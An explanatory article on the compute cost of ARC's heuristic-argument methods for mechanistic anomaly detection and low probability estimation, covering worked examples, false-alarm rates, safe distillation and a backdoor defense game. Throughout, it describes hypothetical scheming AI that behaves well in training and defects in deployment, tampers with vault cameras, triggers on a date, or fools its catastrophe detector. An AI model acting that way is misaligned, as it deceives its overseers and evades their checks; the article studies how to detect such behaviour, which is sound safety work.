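# The run-time cost of heuristic-argument methods for detecting anomalous and catastrophic AI behaviour

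## Heuristic estimators and when their cost is paid

A heuristic argument is a formal explanation of why a mathematical or computational fact holds. Unlike a proof, it leaves room for a later argument to change the conclusion. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, studies such arguments as a way to understand neural networks. A trained network is a very large piece of arithmetic, so "this network rarely produces dangerous output" becomes a mathematical statement once someone defines "dangerous" and specifies the inputs. ARC hopes to find explanations for such statements and derive numbers from them that a developer could use to flag outputs a model produced for unusual reasons, or to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never occurred in testing.

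Whether these methods are practical for a developer depends heavily on when the computation happens. A calculation that runs once before release can use a lot of compute, but repeating it for every query may take far more compute than running the model itself. No complete detector of this kind appears to exist yet, so the evidence on compute requirements comes from proposals, theorems and experiments on small models.

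### Estimating without a proof

Mathematicians often reason heuristically. For example, nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes (pairs of primes two apart, like 11 and 13), but a short calculation suggests that there are. A random number x up to N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N. If we assume that "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, both hold with probability of about 1/ln² N. There are then roughly N/ln² N twin prime pairs below N, which grows without limit as N increases.

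The important step is treating the two events as unrelated. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, propose it as a general default: given estimates for the probabilities of A and B, and no knowledge of how A and B relate, take

P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B)

until someone finds a connection. For twin primes there are connections to find. If x is an odd prime then x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime, and all the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%. Sometimes the correction is total. The same multiplication applied to x and x + 1 also predicts infinitely many pairs of primes, and the prediction is wrong, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even.

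Suppose a logic circuit takes random bits and outputs 1 only if ten internal conditions all hold. Each condition holds half the time and there is no obvious link between them, so the presumption of independence gives an estimate of 2⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. If two of the conditions turn out to almost always agree, checking the second adds almost nothing, and the estimate doubles to about 1 in 512. This revision doesn't require running the circuit. Christiano and colleagues also work through a specific circuit with three input bits, whose last gate outputs 1 when exactly one of two earlier gates does. If each earlier gate outputs 1 with probability 3/8 and the two are independent, the last gate outputs 1 with probability 30/64, or about 0.47. The true value is 0.25, because the two gates share an input and agree more often than independent gates would.

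A heuristic estimator is a program that takes a quantity and a set of heuristic arguments and returns a best estimate of the quantity. It is similar to a proof verifier, which takes a statement and a purported proof and checks whether the proof works. But a verifier establishes nothing about the statement until it receives a valid proof, whereas an estimator always returns a number, even with no arguments. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no arguments, the sensible estimate is twenty times the average digit, 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 moves the estimate to 90.5. With proofs of all twenty digits, the estimate is 78, which is exact.

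A heuristic estimator does not look for arguments itself. Finding the arguments and running the estimator on them are separate steps, and the compute for each can be needed at quite different times.

Good arguments can also reduce the time it takes to compute an estimate. One of the methods in the 2022 paper follows the correlations between gates through a circuit. Tracking every pair in a circuit of n gates takes time proportional to n². If an argument lists the pairs that matter, the estimator can ignore the rest, and its running time grows only with the number of gates plus the number of listed pairs. For correlations among many gates at once, a list can reduce the running time from exponential to polynomial. Both reductions depend on someone knowing which correlations to list.

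These methods are all unfinished. Christiano, Neyman and Xu set out six properties that a good estimator should have. For instance, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates, and it should never contradict a proof it has received. They knew of no estimator with all six. Their own best attempt, cumulant propagation, is still some way from providing a safety guarantee for a language model, because even with three variables it can return a negative estimate for the average of a squared number. In one of their examples, three variables each have variance 1, and the covariance is 0.9 between the first and second and between the second and third. The method treats the missing covariance, between the first and third, as zero and estimates −1.2 for a quantity that cannot be negative.

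### What the two methods should guarantee

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) means flagging an output that looks good for a different reason than the one that explains good outputs on trusted data. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* introduces it with a diamond in a vault. An AI system predicts what the vault's cameras will see. It may predict a picture of a safe diamond because the diamond will stay where it is, or because a thief will tamper with the cameras, and the two predictions can look identical. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives a simpler example of a circuit that accepts three numbers a, b and c either because b is at least as large as the other two, which happens about a third of the time, or because a equals c, which almost never happens. The output "accepted" doesn't show which reason applied, but someone with an explanation of the usual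 acceptances could notice that it fails to cover the rare case. ARC wants a guarantee that MAD will flag any output the trusted explanation does not account for, including types of failure that nobody thought to test for.

Low probability estimation (LPE) means estimating how often a model's output has some property when the property is too rare to appear in samples. The property of most interest is being flagged by a catastrophe detector, a procedure for classifying whether a proposed action would cause large-scale harm. Sampling works badly for such rare properties. If a model fails once in a billion inputs, a test on 10,000 random inputs has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of catching even one failure. Yet *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues) points out that people query language models billions of times a day, and at that rate a one-in-a-billion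 failure happens daily. A rare failure may also become common, as in the example in *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. ARC wants a guarantee that LPE estimates count failures no sample has shown, so its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* looks for methods that do not depend on finding an input where the model misbehaves.

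There is some reason to think this could work in principle. Distinguishing a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² by sampling would take about 2²⁵⁶ samples, more than any computer could ever run. For many circuits, a heuristic argument distinguishes the two with exponentially less computation, much as we got an answer from the ten-condition argument above without running anything.

Nobody has proved either guarantee. According to one ARC researcher's recent account of the agenda, nobody has yet turned MAD into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and work on it has mostly been set aside for now. LPE is better defined, because the probability of a given event on a given distribution of inputs is a definite number, so an estimate of it is either right or wrong. But LPE's guarantee still depends on the catastrophe detector. ARC's *Competing with sampling* acknowledges that a model smarter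 than its detector could find ways to fool it. In that case, even a perfect estimate of how often the detector fires would not give the probability of a catastrophe.

### Paying once and paying on every input

The convenient unit of cost is the forward pass, one run of the model on one input. (A chatbot normally makes a pass for each word or piece of a word that it writes. For simplicity, count each pass as a separate input.) A safety method can add two sorts of cost. The one-off cost, A, covers computation that a developer does during or after training, however much people later use the model. The per-input cost, c, covers computation that recurs with every input in deployment. If the model handles N inputs, then

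total cost = A + N × c

on top of the N passes that the model needs anyway.

Suppose an estimate takes 65,536 forward passes and the deployed model will run one billion, one per input. Making the estimate once, before release, adds about 0.007% to the deployment's compute. Running the same algorithm again for every input adds about 65.5 trillion passes, which multiplies the compute by about 65,000.

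So c has to be small compared with the compute for a single pass. A check that uses as much compute as the pass itself doubles the compute needed to run the model, while one that uses a hundredth as much adds only 1%, which a developer might hardly notice.

A large one-off computation, A, is easier to tolerate because it is divided across all the inputs the model processes. If finding an explanation takes a hundred billion passes, that adds 100 passes per input over a billion inputs, which is prohibitive, but only a tenth of a pass per input over a trillion. The one-off work can also include more than one calculation. A developer who repeated the 65,536-pass estimate at 10,000 points during training would use about 655 million passes, roughly two-thirds of the compute needed to run the model once on each of a billion inputs. That is a substantial amount of compute, but it is fixed before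 deployment and does not grow with use.

With MAD as ARC proposed it, the developer finds the explanation once but must check every new output against it for as long as the model is in use. With ARC's main proposal for LPE, the developer estimates the chance of catastrophe before deployment and trains the model to lower it, and c can then be zero. However, LPE provides less information, because it gives only a probability over an assumed distribution of inputs, whereas MAD would give a verdict on each particular output. If the real inputs differ from that distribution, the LPE estimate may no longer apply.

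### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the extra cost of making an AI system safe, compared with building it without that effort. A developer under competitive pressure may refuse a large one. The same ARC researcher hopes for a "manageable alignment tax", and ARC proposes to keep it manageable by putting most of it into A. Neyman suggests that a developer could learn the arguments in parallel with training the network, using the same method, gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments. ARC's working idea is to set the compute budget for this search as a percentage of the model's training compute. For a training run that cost $100 million, a 5% budget would be $5 million, regardless of how many people later used the model.

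Whether a modest percentage is enough depends on how hard it is to explain a behaviour compared with producing it. The two main bets of ARC's agenda are that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned as executive director in 2026, calls the first very likely but puts the second at "less than 50-50". He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. If the second bet fails, the one-off compute needed to find an explanation could be many times that used for training, which would be too much even when averaged over any plausible amount of use.

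Even with ample compute, a search for explanations can explain the wrong things. A model may have learned that dropped cups fall and that tides follow the Moon without having any theory that connects the two. A search rewarded for deep explanations might use all its compute rediscovering gravity, which the model never learned, and never reach the part of the network that produces dangerous behaviour. The search should take such facts about the world as given and explain only what the network does with them. Christiano lists a separation of this sort among the goals that ARC has not yet reached. Until someone achieves it, setting the search's compute at a percentage of training compute limits how much it uses but doesn't ensure that it explains the network's behaviour.

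The budget also has to be available during training, because ARC wants to record structure as training adds it to the weights. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a trained network were that opaque, analysing its weights would not help explain its behaviour, and a record of how they formed might be the only way to understand it. But many developers build new products by further training an existing base model. No such record exists for those models, so A might have to include retraining the base model from scratch.

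## Checking every output against an explanation

Mechanistic anomaly detection repeats a calculation for every output, so the compute it needs depends mostly on that calculation. Nobody has settled on an algorithm, but the published descriptions are specific enough to count the operations in several versions. One would add far less than 1% to the compute for running a model, while another, done naively, would need about a billion forward passes to check a single plan.

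### From an explanation to a flag

In 2024 Christiano and colleagues wrote the procedure out in symbols. Take a model M and a loss L, which is a score that is low when an output looks good. (The score may come from a second network that predicts how people would rate the output.) M's average loss on trusted data is low. The developer searches for a set of heuristic arguments, Π, from which the heuristic estimator G can work out that it should be low:

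G(average loss on trusted data | Π) is low

The bar means "given". With no arguments, G has no information about how M works, so it should return the loss of a network with random weights, which would be high. Arguments that describe M's structure lower the estimate. Π therefore has to contain reasons for M's success, not just a record of it.

Now a new input x* arrives, and M again gets a low loss. The developer computes

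G(loss on x* | Π)

which is an estimate of M's loss on this one input from the reasons in Π alone. If the estimate is low, the reasons behind M's usual success also account for its success here. If the estimate is high, M did well for some reason outside Π, and the developer flags x*.

Suppose an untrained network would have a loss of 10, M's loss averages 0.5 on trusted data, and Π lowers the estimate of that average to 0.6. On one new input, M's loss is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.7, so the output passes. On another, M's loss is 0.4, slightly better than usual, but the estimate is 8. The developer flags this output because Π does not explain the low loss. If M is a financial assistant, its low loss on trusted data might come from good investment decisions, and its low loss on the flagged input from a money-laundering scheme that the loss function did not penalize.

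The developer can measure the loss by running the model, but the measured loss is low for both good investments and money laundering, so it can't distinguish them. The method therefore relies on the gap between the measured loss and G's estimate. G must not reproduce M's full computation on x*, even though the extra compute would make its estimate more accurate, because the estimate would then always match the true, low loss and G would never flag anything.

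MAD also differs from ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for unusual inputs. MAD should flag only inputs that the model handles in an unusual way. As ARC points out, those inputs may be ordinary, and the model may handle an unusual input normally.

### What the explanation has to cover

The example of the diamond in the vault illustrates the kind of reasons Π must contain. Suppose the diamond looks the same from one predicted video frame to the next because the cameras receive light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms. Now suppose the model predicts the video of a heist in which a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The picture still doesn't change, but the usual explanation no longer accounts for this because the arrangement of atoms was not stable. The developer should therefore flag the prediction.

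ARC argues that this would work even if the fake matched the diamond atom for atom. A diamond normally keeps its shape because small disturbances are too weak to rearrange it. In the heist, someone carefully engineered an enormous disturbance to end in the same arrangement. If a robber did something that left the usual explanation entirely intact, ARC thinks one could plausibly say that the robber hadn't stolen the diamond.

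Checking outputs against an explanation only works if the explanation follows the model's actual computation. "The model predicts this picture because training rewarded accurate predictions" is also true when the model correctly predicts that a thief will fool the cameras. Explanations that refer to goals have a similar problem. If an AI system guards the vault, "the guard is competent and its goal is for the cameras to show a diamond" fits equally well whether the AI protects the diamond or tampers with the cameras.

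Yet such explanations are hard to avoid altogether. I expect food in a shop tomorrow because the staff are competent and stocking shelves is their job, without knowing which lorry will bring it. A researcher who worked at ARC until January 2025 and has since written about the obstacles to its agenda says he never learned how far ARC would let an explanation rely on goals. If Π relies on them too heavily, the detector will miss tampering, however much compute it uses.

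### The cost of one estimate

The search for Π is part of the one-off compute, A. The per-input compute, c, covers both measuring the loss on x* and estimating it. If the loss comes from a second network as large as M, measuring it takes about one extra forward pass. That alone doubles the compute for running the model, unless the developer was already scoring every output for another purpose.

The estimate needs a method that works on a single input, and most of the methods so far deal with averages. Here is a small example of how one might convert between them. Suppose a network multiplies two of its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an output). Call them a and b, and suppose they average 2 and 3 on trusted data. Their product is exactly

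ab = 6 + 3(a − 2) + 2(b − 3) + (a − 2)(b − 3)

The last term is the interaction between a and b. The estimator keeps it only if Π lists a and b as a pair that matters. If a new input makes both activations 10, their product is 100, but the estimate without the last term is 6 + 24 + 14 = 44. The missing 56 comes from an interaction that isn't in the explanation of trusted behaviour.

The estimator has to carry such estimates through every layer of the network, from the input to the loss. It uses each weight at least once, as a forward pass does, so it performs at least roughly as many multiplications. This simple form of MAD would therefore add about one forward pass of computation per input, plus any computation for the listed pairs. This figure comes from counting a toy method's operations, not from a measurement, and nobody has shown that the method would detect anomalies in a large network.

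### Looking for outliers in the features that matter

*Heuristic Arguments* (Neyman, 2023) describes a version that could use much less compute. The developer extracts features from the explanation, each a quantity computed from the model's activations, and checks whether they take unusual values on new inputs.

Neyman sees two problems with looking for outliers directly in the activations. A simple test treats all directions in activation space as equally important, although some affect the model's behaviour much more than others. It also works best if the difference between normal and anomalous behaviour is a linear function of the activations, which it may not be. He gives the product of three activations as an example of a feature that an explanation might use instead.

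To see why a product could help, suppose three activations are each either +1 or −1. On trusted data, four combinations occur equally often:

(+1, +1, +1), (+1, −1, −1), (−1, +1, −1), (−1, −1, +1)

A new input produces (−1, −1, −1). On trusted data, each activation is −1 half the time and each pair is (−1, −1) a quarter of the time, so no single activation or pair looks unusual. But the product of all three has always been +1, and now it is −1. A detector will flag the input if it tracks this product, but not if it tracks only single activations and pairs.

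The difficulty is the number of products to track. Neyman gives no compute figures, but the multiplications are easy to count. A dense layer 4,096 activations wide, which connects every activation to every activation in the next layer, takes 4,096 × 4,096, or about 16.8 million, multiplications. A layer of that width has about 8.4 million pairs of activations, so computing every pairwise product takes about half as many multiplications as one dense layer. It also has about 11.4 billion triples, and computing all of their products takes about as many multiplications as 680 dense layers.

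A comparison with the whole model is more useful. Suppose the model has 32 points where a detector could read activations, and a forward pass takes seven billion multiplications.

| Features computed for each input | Multiplications | Compared with one forward pass |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10,000 chosen triple products | 20,000 | 0.0003% |
| All pairs at one point | 8.4 million | 0.12% |
| All pairs across all 32 points | 8.6 billion | 1.2 passes |
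| All triples at one point | 11.4 billion | 1.6 passes |
| All triples within each of the 32 points | 366 billion | 52 passes |

These figures cover only the features, and the outlier test needs further computation. This adds little if the test treats each feature separately, but a standard test that allows for correlations among k features takes about k² multiplications. For 10,000 features that is 100 million, or about 1.4% of a pass. For all 8.4 million pairs at one point it is about 70 trillion, or 10,000 passes, which makes the test impractical even though the pairs themselves seemed to need little computation.

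This approach is practical only if the explanation selects a small number of features. Choosing 10,000 useful triples out of 11.4 billion is a hard search, but a developer can do it once and count the compute as part of A. If the search works, c could be close to 1% of a pass. This is the main reason to think that MAD might not need to double the compute used to run a model.

This saving carries a risk, because an anomaly could work through activations that none of the chosen features include, leaving every feature within its normal range. Neyman therefore also proposes using the features to predict how well the model will do on the new input. If the features are not enough to explain the model's success, the developer flags the input. This prediction requires extra computation, and the amount depends on how complicated the route is from the features to the model's reward.

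### Leaving out parts of the explanation

A good explanation of trusted behaviour can be so complete that it includes mechanisms a detector should flag. Even if nobody tampered with a camera in the trusted data, the model may assign tampering a small probability. The best explanation of why the diamond usually appears safe would then include tampering as one of the mechanisms, and a detector that accepts any mechanism in the explanation would accept tampering.

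ARC proposes to deal with this by considering parts of the explanation. The developer picks a small number ε, larger than the share of the behaviour that could come from bad mechanisms. Any part of the explanation that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the trusted behaviour is "plausibly good", since what it leaves out might be exactly the bad mechanisms. For a new input, the detector finds the plausibly good part that explains the output least well, and flags the output if that part fails to explain it.

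Suppose there are four reasons why the diamond appears safe. In 95% of cases nobody tries to steal it, in 4% a guard stops the thief, in 0.95% the vault door jams, and in 0.05% someone tampers with the cameras. If ε is 0.1%, tampering is the only mechanism rare enough to leave out of the explanation, so the detector flags an output that depends on tampering and passes one that depends on a jammed door. If ε is 1%, the jammed door is also rare enough to leave out, so the detector flags that output too. The developer has to choose ε without knowing which mechanisms are bad.

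Searching through the parts of an explanation can take a lot of computation. An explanation with n mechanisms has 2ⁿ parts, so 20 mechanisms give about a million. If testing each part took a hundredth of a forward pass, checking one input would take about 10,500 passes. With 100 mechanisms, there would be too many parts for any computer to test.

If exactly one mechanism is responsible for each output, the detector does not need to search. It can look up that mechanism's share of trusted behaviour and compare it with ε. If several mechanisms share responsibility, the search becomes a version of the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. The items are the mechanisms to leave out. Each mechanism's value is how much of the new output it explains, and its weight is its share of trusted behaviour. Exact solutions can be slow, but ranking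 the mechanisms by value per unit of weight gives a quick bound that errs on the side of flagging.

ARC expects real explanations to be messier than this, with mechanisms whose effects don't simply sum. It hopes the same approach will still work, provided choosing parts of an explanation resembles choosing terms from a sum. If the search could sort individual cases into good and bad arbitrarily, its result for any particular input would be uninformative. The compute this step needs therefore depends on what form explanations take, which nobody knows yet.

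### The cost of false alarms

A cheap check can still be expensive to use if it often flags harmless outputs, because somebody has to review them. If f is the fraction of inputs that raise a false alarm and r is the cost of reviewing one, the average cost per input is

c + f × r

Suppose a slow, trusted model needs a million forward passes to review a flagged input. If one input in a million triggers a false alarm, these reviews add an average of one forward pass per input, which is as much computation as running the monitored model itself.

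In an interview on Filan's podcast, ARC researcher Mark Xu distinguishes between inputs that come from the same distribution as the trusted data and inputs that don't. He is fairly optimistic about the first kind. If a model has processed a million trusted inputs, anything that happens much more often than once in a million should already have appeared. A detector could then flag every mechanism it hasn't seen before and still have a false-alarm rate of around one in a million. Over a billion inputs that would be about 1,000 false alarms, and more trusted data would reduce the number further.

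I think this is too optimistic if there are many rare but harmless mechanisms. Suppose there are 10,000 of them, and each occurs once in a million inputs. About 37% will be missing from a random sample of a million. The missing ones will account for about 0.37% of future inputs, causing 3.7 million false alarms per billion inputs. If each review takes a million passes, reviews will add an average of about 3,700 passes per input. Whether Xu's figure holds therefore depends on how finely the detector distinguishes mechanisms. He hopes it would use broad categories, so that a model using the same algorithm as before to add two larger numbers than it has ever seen would not raise an alarm.

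In ARC's extreme example of the same problem, there are a billion equally important types of object permanence and ε is one in a billion. An explanation could leave out any one type and still be plausibly good, so the detector can't distinguish that type from tampering. ARC considers such false alarms on familiar inputs mild and manageable, because the developer can choose a smaller ε or ask the AI for plans whose reasons follow the usual distribution more closely.

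New situations are harder. Suppose the trusted data contains no attempts to steal the diamond, but in deployment somebody tries and the AI stops them with a clever defence. The diamond is safe for a reason that never occurred in the trusted data, so the detector may flag the defence just as it would flag tampering.

The former ARC researcher gives a more extreme example, in which a thief attacks with a swarm of nanobots and the AI builds its own swarm, which shoots down the attackers so that the diamond falls back into place. He finds it hard to believe that any definition would say the diamond is still there for the usual reason in this case, while counting camera tampering as anomalous. ARC researchers agreed that such extreme cases would probably cause false alarms. He suspected that a different type of drill might be enough to cause one, while others expected that it would take something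 much stranger. This disagreement can't be settled without an algorithm.

Making the detector less sensitive might cause it to miss real attacks. Xu discusses an AI that behaves well before day 50 and turns against people from then on. If all the trusted data comes from the first 40 days, the explanation has to include that the date check always gave the same result. On day 50 the result changes, so the detector should flag the output. But if a harmless model's trusted data ended in 2023, the same rule would flag that model the first time it encountered the year 2024.

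It is also unclear whether a scheming AI would count as anomalous. Such an AI might behave well during training because that helps it gain power later, and attack in deployment because that helps it gain power now. The former ARC researcher argues that the AI could be doing both for the "usual reason". ARC replies that the AI's outputs depend on different things in the two cases. On trusted data, they vary with its beliefs about the world, while its decision to report those beliefs honestly stays fixed. In an attack, they vary with what it would be useful to make people believe. A detector that explains variation in this way might tell the two apart, though the distinction is less clear if the trusted data already contains small acts of sabotage.

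When an alarm is true, ARC suggests shutting the system down and retraining it on the case that caused the alarm. Retraining after each alarm would be another recurring expense. In some high-stakes situations, even a brief shutdown could be catastrophic, or people may not be able to judge the flagged case well enough to retrain the system on it.

### Testing for tampering by deleting actions

ARC has an idea for telling a new defence from tampering. Suppose the vault has a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If the AI stops a thief, both sensors look normal because the diamond is safe. If someone tampers with both sensors, no single fact makes them both look normal. ARC suggests requiring the search through partial explanations to find one that explains each sensor's reading separately on the new input, while explaining as little as possible of the agreement between them. Tampering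 would fail this test, but a new defence would pass, because any explanation of the two readings goes through the diamond's safety, which also explains why they agree.

A more concrete version tests subsets of the AI's actions, assuming we have a model that can predict what the sensors would show if the AI carried out only part of its plan. Removing half the actions from an honest defence might let the thief succeed, and both cameras would then show an empty vault. With a tampering plan, the same change might instead leave one camera showing a diamond and the other showing none. The detector flags the plan if the model predicts that the cameras would disagree for any subset of the actions.

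A plan with 30 actions has 2³⁰ subsets, or about 1.07 billion. At one forward pass per subset, checking the plan takes about as much compute as running the model on every input in the billion-input deployment from the previous section. Each additional action doubles the compute required.

The former ARC researcher lists this as an obvious objection but isn't very worried about it, since he thinks some efficient search would probably work. A simple example supports him. Suppose a tampering plan has ten preparatory actions that must all happen, and ten alternative ways of fooling each of two cameras, any one of which would be enough. Deleting any single action reveals nothing, because either a preparatory step is missing and both deceptions fail, or another alternative still works. But the detector can try deleting the actions one after another. If both cameras still show a diamond after a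 deletion, it leaves that action out, and if both show an empty vault, it puts the action back. Eventually it will remove the last way of fooling one camera while the other still shows a diamond. This takes at most 30 predictions after the initial one, whereas checking every subset of the actions would take about a billion.

This shortcut assumes that deleting an action never makes the deception more effective, and it can fail if both deceptions depend on exactly the same actions. Even an exhaustive search would fail against some plans. For example, the AI might hire one person to tamper with both cameras, so that deleting the hiring action undoes both deceptions. ARC hopes that a detector could instead delete parts of the explanation, such as the step in which the accomplice reaches the second camera. But it is unclear what deleting part of an explanation would mean. For instance, an honest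 defence also depends on gravity, and nobody has worked out what the model should predict if the detector deletes gravity.

The test can also produce false alarms. If a thief is trying to tamper with the cameras and the AI protects each of them, deleting half of its protective actions leaves some cameras exposed. The cameras then contradict each other, even though the AI did nothing wrong. ARC acknowledges this weakness and has no solution yet. The billion predictions may be avoidable, but nobody has shown that the test would be reliable, however much compute it used.

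### Where the proposal stands

When ARC published its MAD proposal in 2022, about a third of its research was on using explanations to detect anomalies, and it was starting with a special case simple enough for its existing methods. It has also often worked on an easier version called safe distillation, in which a slow trusted model defines the right answer. ARC postponed the two-sensor idea until there was a clearer account of what explanations would look like.

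ARC has since mostly set aside the rest of MAD too. In his June 2026 account of ARC's research, Mike Winer marks it "(Optional)" in the list of ingredients for the overall plan. He says he can't begin to explain how it would work and doesn't get the sense that anyone else at ARC can either. Many of his colleagues are still optimistic that it is possible, and he thinks a working version would fix both deceptive alignment and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing what the developer wanted). The former ARC researcher is more pessimistic. He is more worried by the lack of any idea of what the algorithm would look like than by the particular obstacles he describes.

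ARC's priorities changed partly because it has to find explanations before it can use them, and finding them at all is probably the main bottleneck. Christiano still believes that explanations could help developers reward good outcomes only when those outcomes have the right causes, but he writes in *Returning to ARC* that ARC has spent little time on this recently.

In 2026, a researcher who had returned to ARC replied to the former researcher's criticisms, saying that ARC no longer plans to choose which behaviours to explain and now hopes to learn a single explanation of the whole network during training. For a network with a trillion parameters, the explanation would also have roughly a trillion. The reply doesn't discuss what this would mean for MAD, but using every parameter of such an explanation once would take about as much arithmetic as a forward pass. To bring c well below one pass,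 a detector would have to find the small part of the explanation that matters for each input without reading the rest.

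## Can a detector run as fast as the model it watches?

Safe distillation avoids much of the difficulty of mechanistic anomaly detection, which comes from deciding which reasons count as unusual. A developer trains a fast model, U, to give the same answers as T, a slower, trusted model that uses long chains of reasoning. But U may be a schemer that copies T during training and departs from it once it recognises that it is in deployment. The detector has to flag the outputs where U departs from T, in about the time U takes to run.

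Suppose for simplicity that every answer is yes or no, so that U can learn to agree with T almost always. U will still make some unintentional mistakes, and so will the detector. The detector needs a low rate of false alarms and a high chance of catching U when it deliberately departs from T's answer.

Without the time limit there would be no problem to solve, because a developer could run T on every input and either check U's answers against T's or use T's answers and never build U. Suppose T needs 10,000 forward passes for each answer and U needs one. Running T on a billion inputs would take 10 trillion passes, compared with one billion for U. Spot checks don't help much. Running T on a random one in 10,000 inputs adds an average of one pass per input, which doubles the compute. If U departs from T only once, at the moment when it matters most, the spot checks have a 1 in 10,000 chance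 of catching it.

### Reading T's answer out of U

A simple argument for why a fast detector should be possible is that U solves the same problems as T, so the computation that produces the right answer must be somewhere inside U. If U deliberately gives a wrong answer, the detector could read the right one from the part of U that normally produces it. If U skips that part when it departs from T, the detector could run the part itself, which would take at most about one more pass.

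The argument leaves out how to find the right part of U and how having T would help. The former ARC researcher remembers a vague plan to look for correspondences, meaning parts of U that do the same job as parts of T. He is very pessimistic about this and gives chess as an example. Let T be minimax, the algorithm that considers every legal move, every reply to it and so on to the end of the game, and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. Let U be a neural network that plays very well. If each position has 30 legal moves, looking ten moves ahead for each side means considering 30²⁰ sequences, or about 3.5 × 10²⁹. U chooses its move in a single pass, so it can't be doing anything like the same search. The two will often agree, but he can't imagine catching U's deliberately bad moves by matching its activations to steps of minimax.

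He thinks the situation is about as hopeless with realistic models. U might answer in one pass where T writes pages of reasoning. If T can also search the web or consult people, U's agreement with T depends partly on what websites and people tend to say. U learned those patterns from data, and a precise mathematical argument about the two models couldn't derive them.

The chess example is a good objection to matching U's parts with T's, but a fast detector might not need to do that. Suppose U consists of a good move-picker and a switch that replaces its choice with a blunder in certain positions. A detector that found the switch could flag the blunders without explaining why the good moves agree with minimax. T would then be needed only for examples of good moves. The former researcher similarly concludes that a reliable slow model doesn't help much beyond supplying trusted examples. If he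 is right, safe distillation has a clearer definition of an anomaly than general MAD but is otherwise about as hard.

### Telling two mechanisms apart

Finding the switch is only useful if the detector can tell which mechanism produced the output on a particular input. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* lists this as one of three challenges, along with formalizing heuristic arguments and finding explanations for important behaviours. Paul Christiano takes seriously the possibility that it is impossible, and asks in ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* whether a behaviour could arise in two quite different ways, with no fast method for telling which one was responsible.

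His best candidate comes from testing whether numbers are prime. To test a number n, the Fermat test picks a random a below n and calculates the remainder when aⁿ is divided by n. If the remainder is a, n passes. Every prime passes, and most other numbers fail. For example, with n = 7 and a = 3, 3⁷ is 2,187, which leaves a remainder of 3, so 7 passes. With n = 15 and a = 2, 2¹⁵ is 32,768, which leaves a remainder of 8, so 15 fails. The test is fast even for numbers with hundreds of digits, because repeated squaring reaches very large powers in few steps.

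A few numbers that aren't prime, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. A number n with no repeated prime factors passes for every a exactly when p − 1 divides n − 1 for each prime factor p. A prime meets this condition trivially, since its only prime factor is itself, but 561 meets it by coincidence, since 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560.

Someone who knows only the Fermat test might use it to search for a large prime with some extra property. If the property is rare among primes but common among other numbers, the search may return a Carmichael number. In Christiano's analogy, passing the test corresponds to cameras showing smiling people, being prime to the people really being happy, and being a Carmichael number to someone having tampered with the cameras.

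Mathematicians eventually found fast ways to tell the two apart. If n is prime, the only remainders whose square leaves a remainder of 1 are 1 and n − 1. The Miller–Rabin test looks for exceptions. For 561, starting from 2³⁵ and squaring repeatedly gives remainders of 263, 166, 67 and 1. Squaring 67 leaves a remainder of 1, but 67 is neither 1 nor 560, so 561 can't be prime. Calculating 2⁵⁶⁰ produces these remainders anyway, so the Miller–Rabin test takes hardly any longer than the Fermat test. In the terms of the earlier sections, c is almost unchanged. The hard part was the one-off work of finding the test, which nobody managed until the 1970s.

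Christiano worries that gradient descent could learn something like the Fermat test without being able to learn something like the more complicated Miller–Rabin test. He would be more optimistic if there were a general method for strengthening a test with a small addition, such as a list of which steps to randomize. But a method that worked for the Fermat test would have to derive a fact about primes without using any facts about numbers, which he thinks would be difficult.

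He doesn't know of any function for which two clearly distinct mechanisms give the same output and no fast method separates them. Primes and Carmichael numbers come closest, but good tests can tell them apart. Even so, he guesses there is only about a 20% chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering with sensors. It would be a striking claim about every possible circuit, and failing to find a counterexample is weak evidence when nobody has defined "distinct mechanism" precisely.

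If the claim is false, MAD alone can't be a complete solution. Training the model to report tampering honestly could fail too, since the model can't learn to recognise something that no efficient algorithm recognises. Detection may be easier if U is deliberately scheming, because U has to work out when to defect within its own running time. The detector would still have to find that computation among everything else U computes.

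### A game between an attacker and a defender

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a mathematical question. A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on a secret trigger but normally on almost all other inputs. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares a scheming model to a backdoored version of an honest one, where the trigger is whatever convinces the model that it is safe to defect.

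The defender doesn't have to find the backdoor by inspecting the model in isolation. In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed that, under cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant backdoors that nobody can efficiently detect that way. A detector in deployment only has to judge the input in front of it, so the game works as follows:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from some agreed class. The function answers 0 or 1.
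2. The rules pick a random trigger, x*, from the distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, with a 50% chance of each, and has to say which.

The defender sees a complete description of the function and can run it on other random inputs. Guessing wins half the time. A class of functions is defendable if the defender has a strategy that wins almost always, even against an attacker who knows it.

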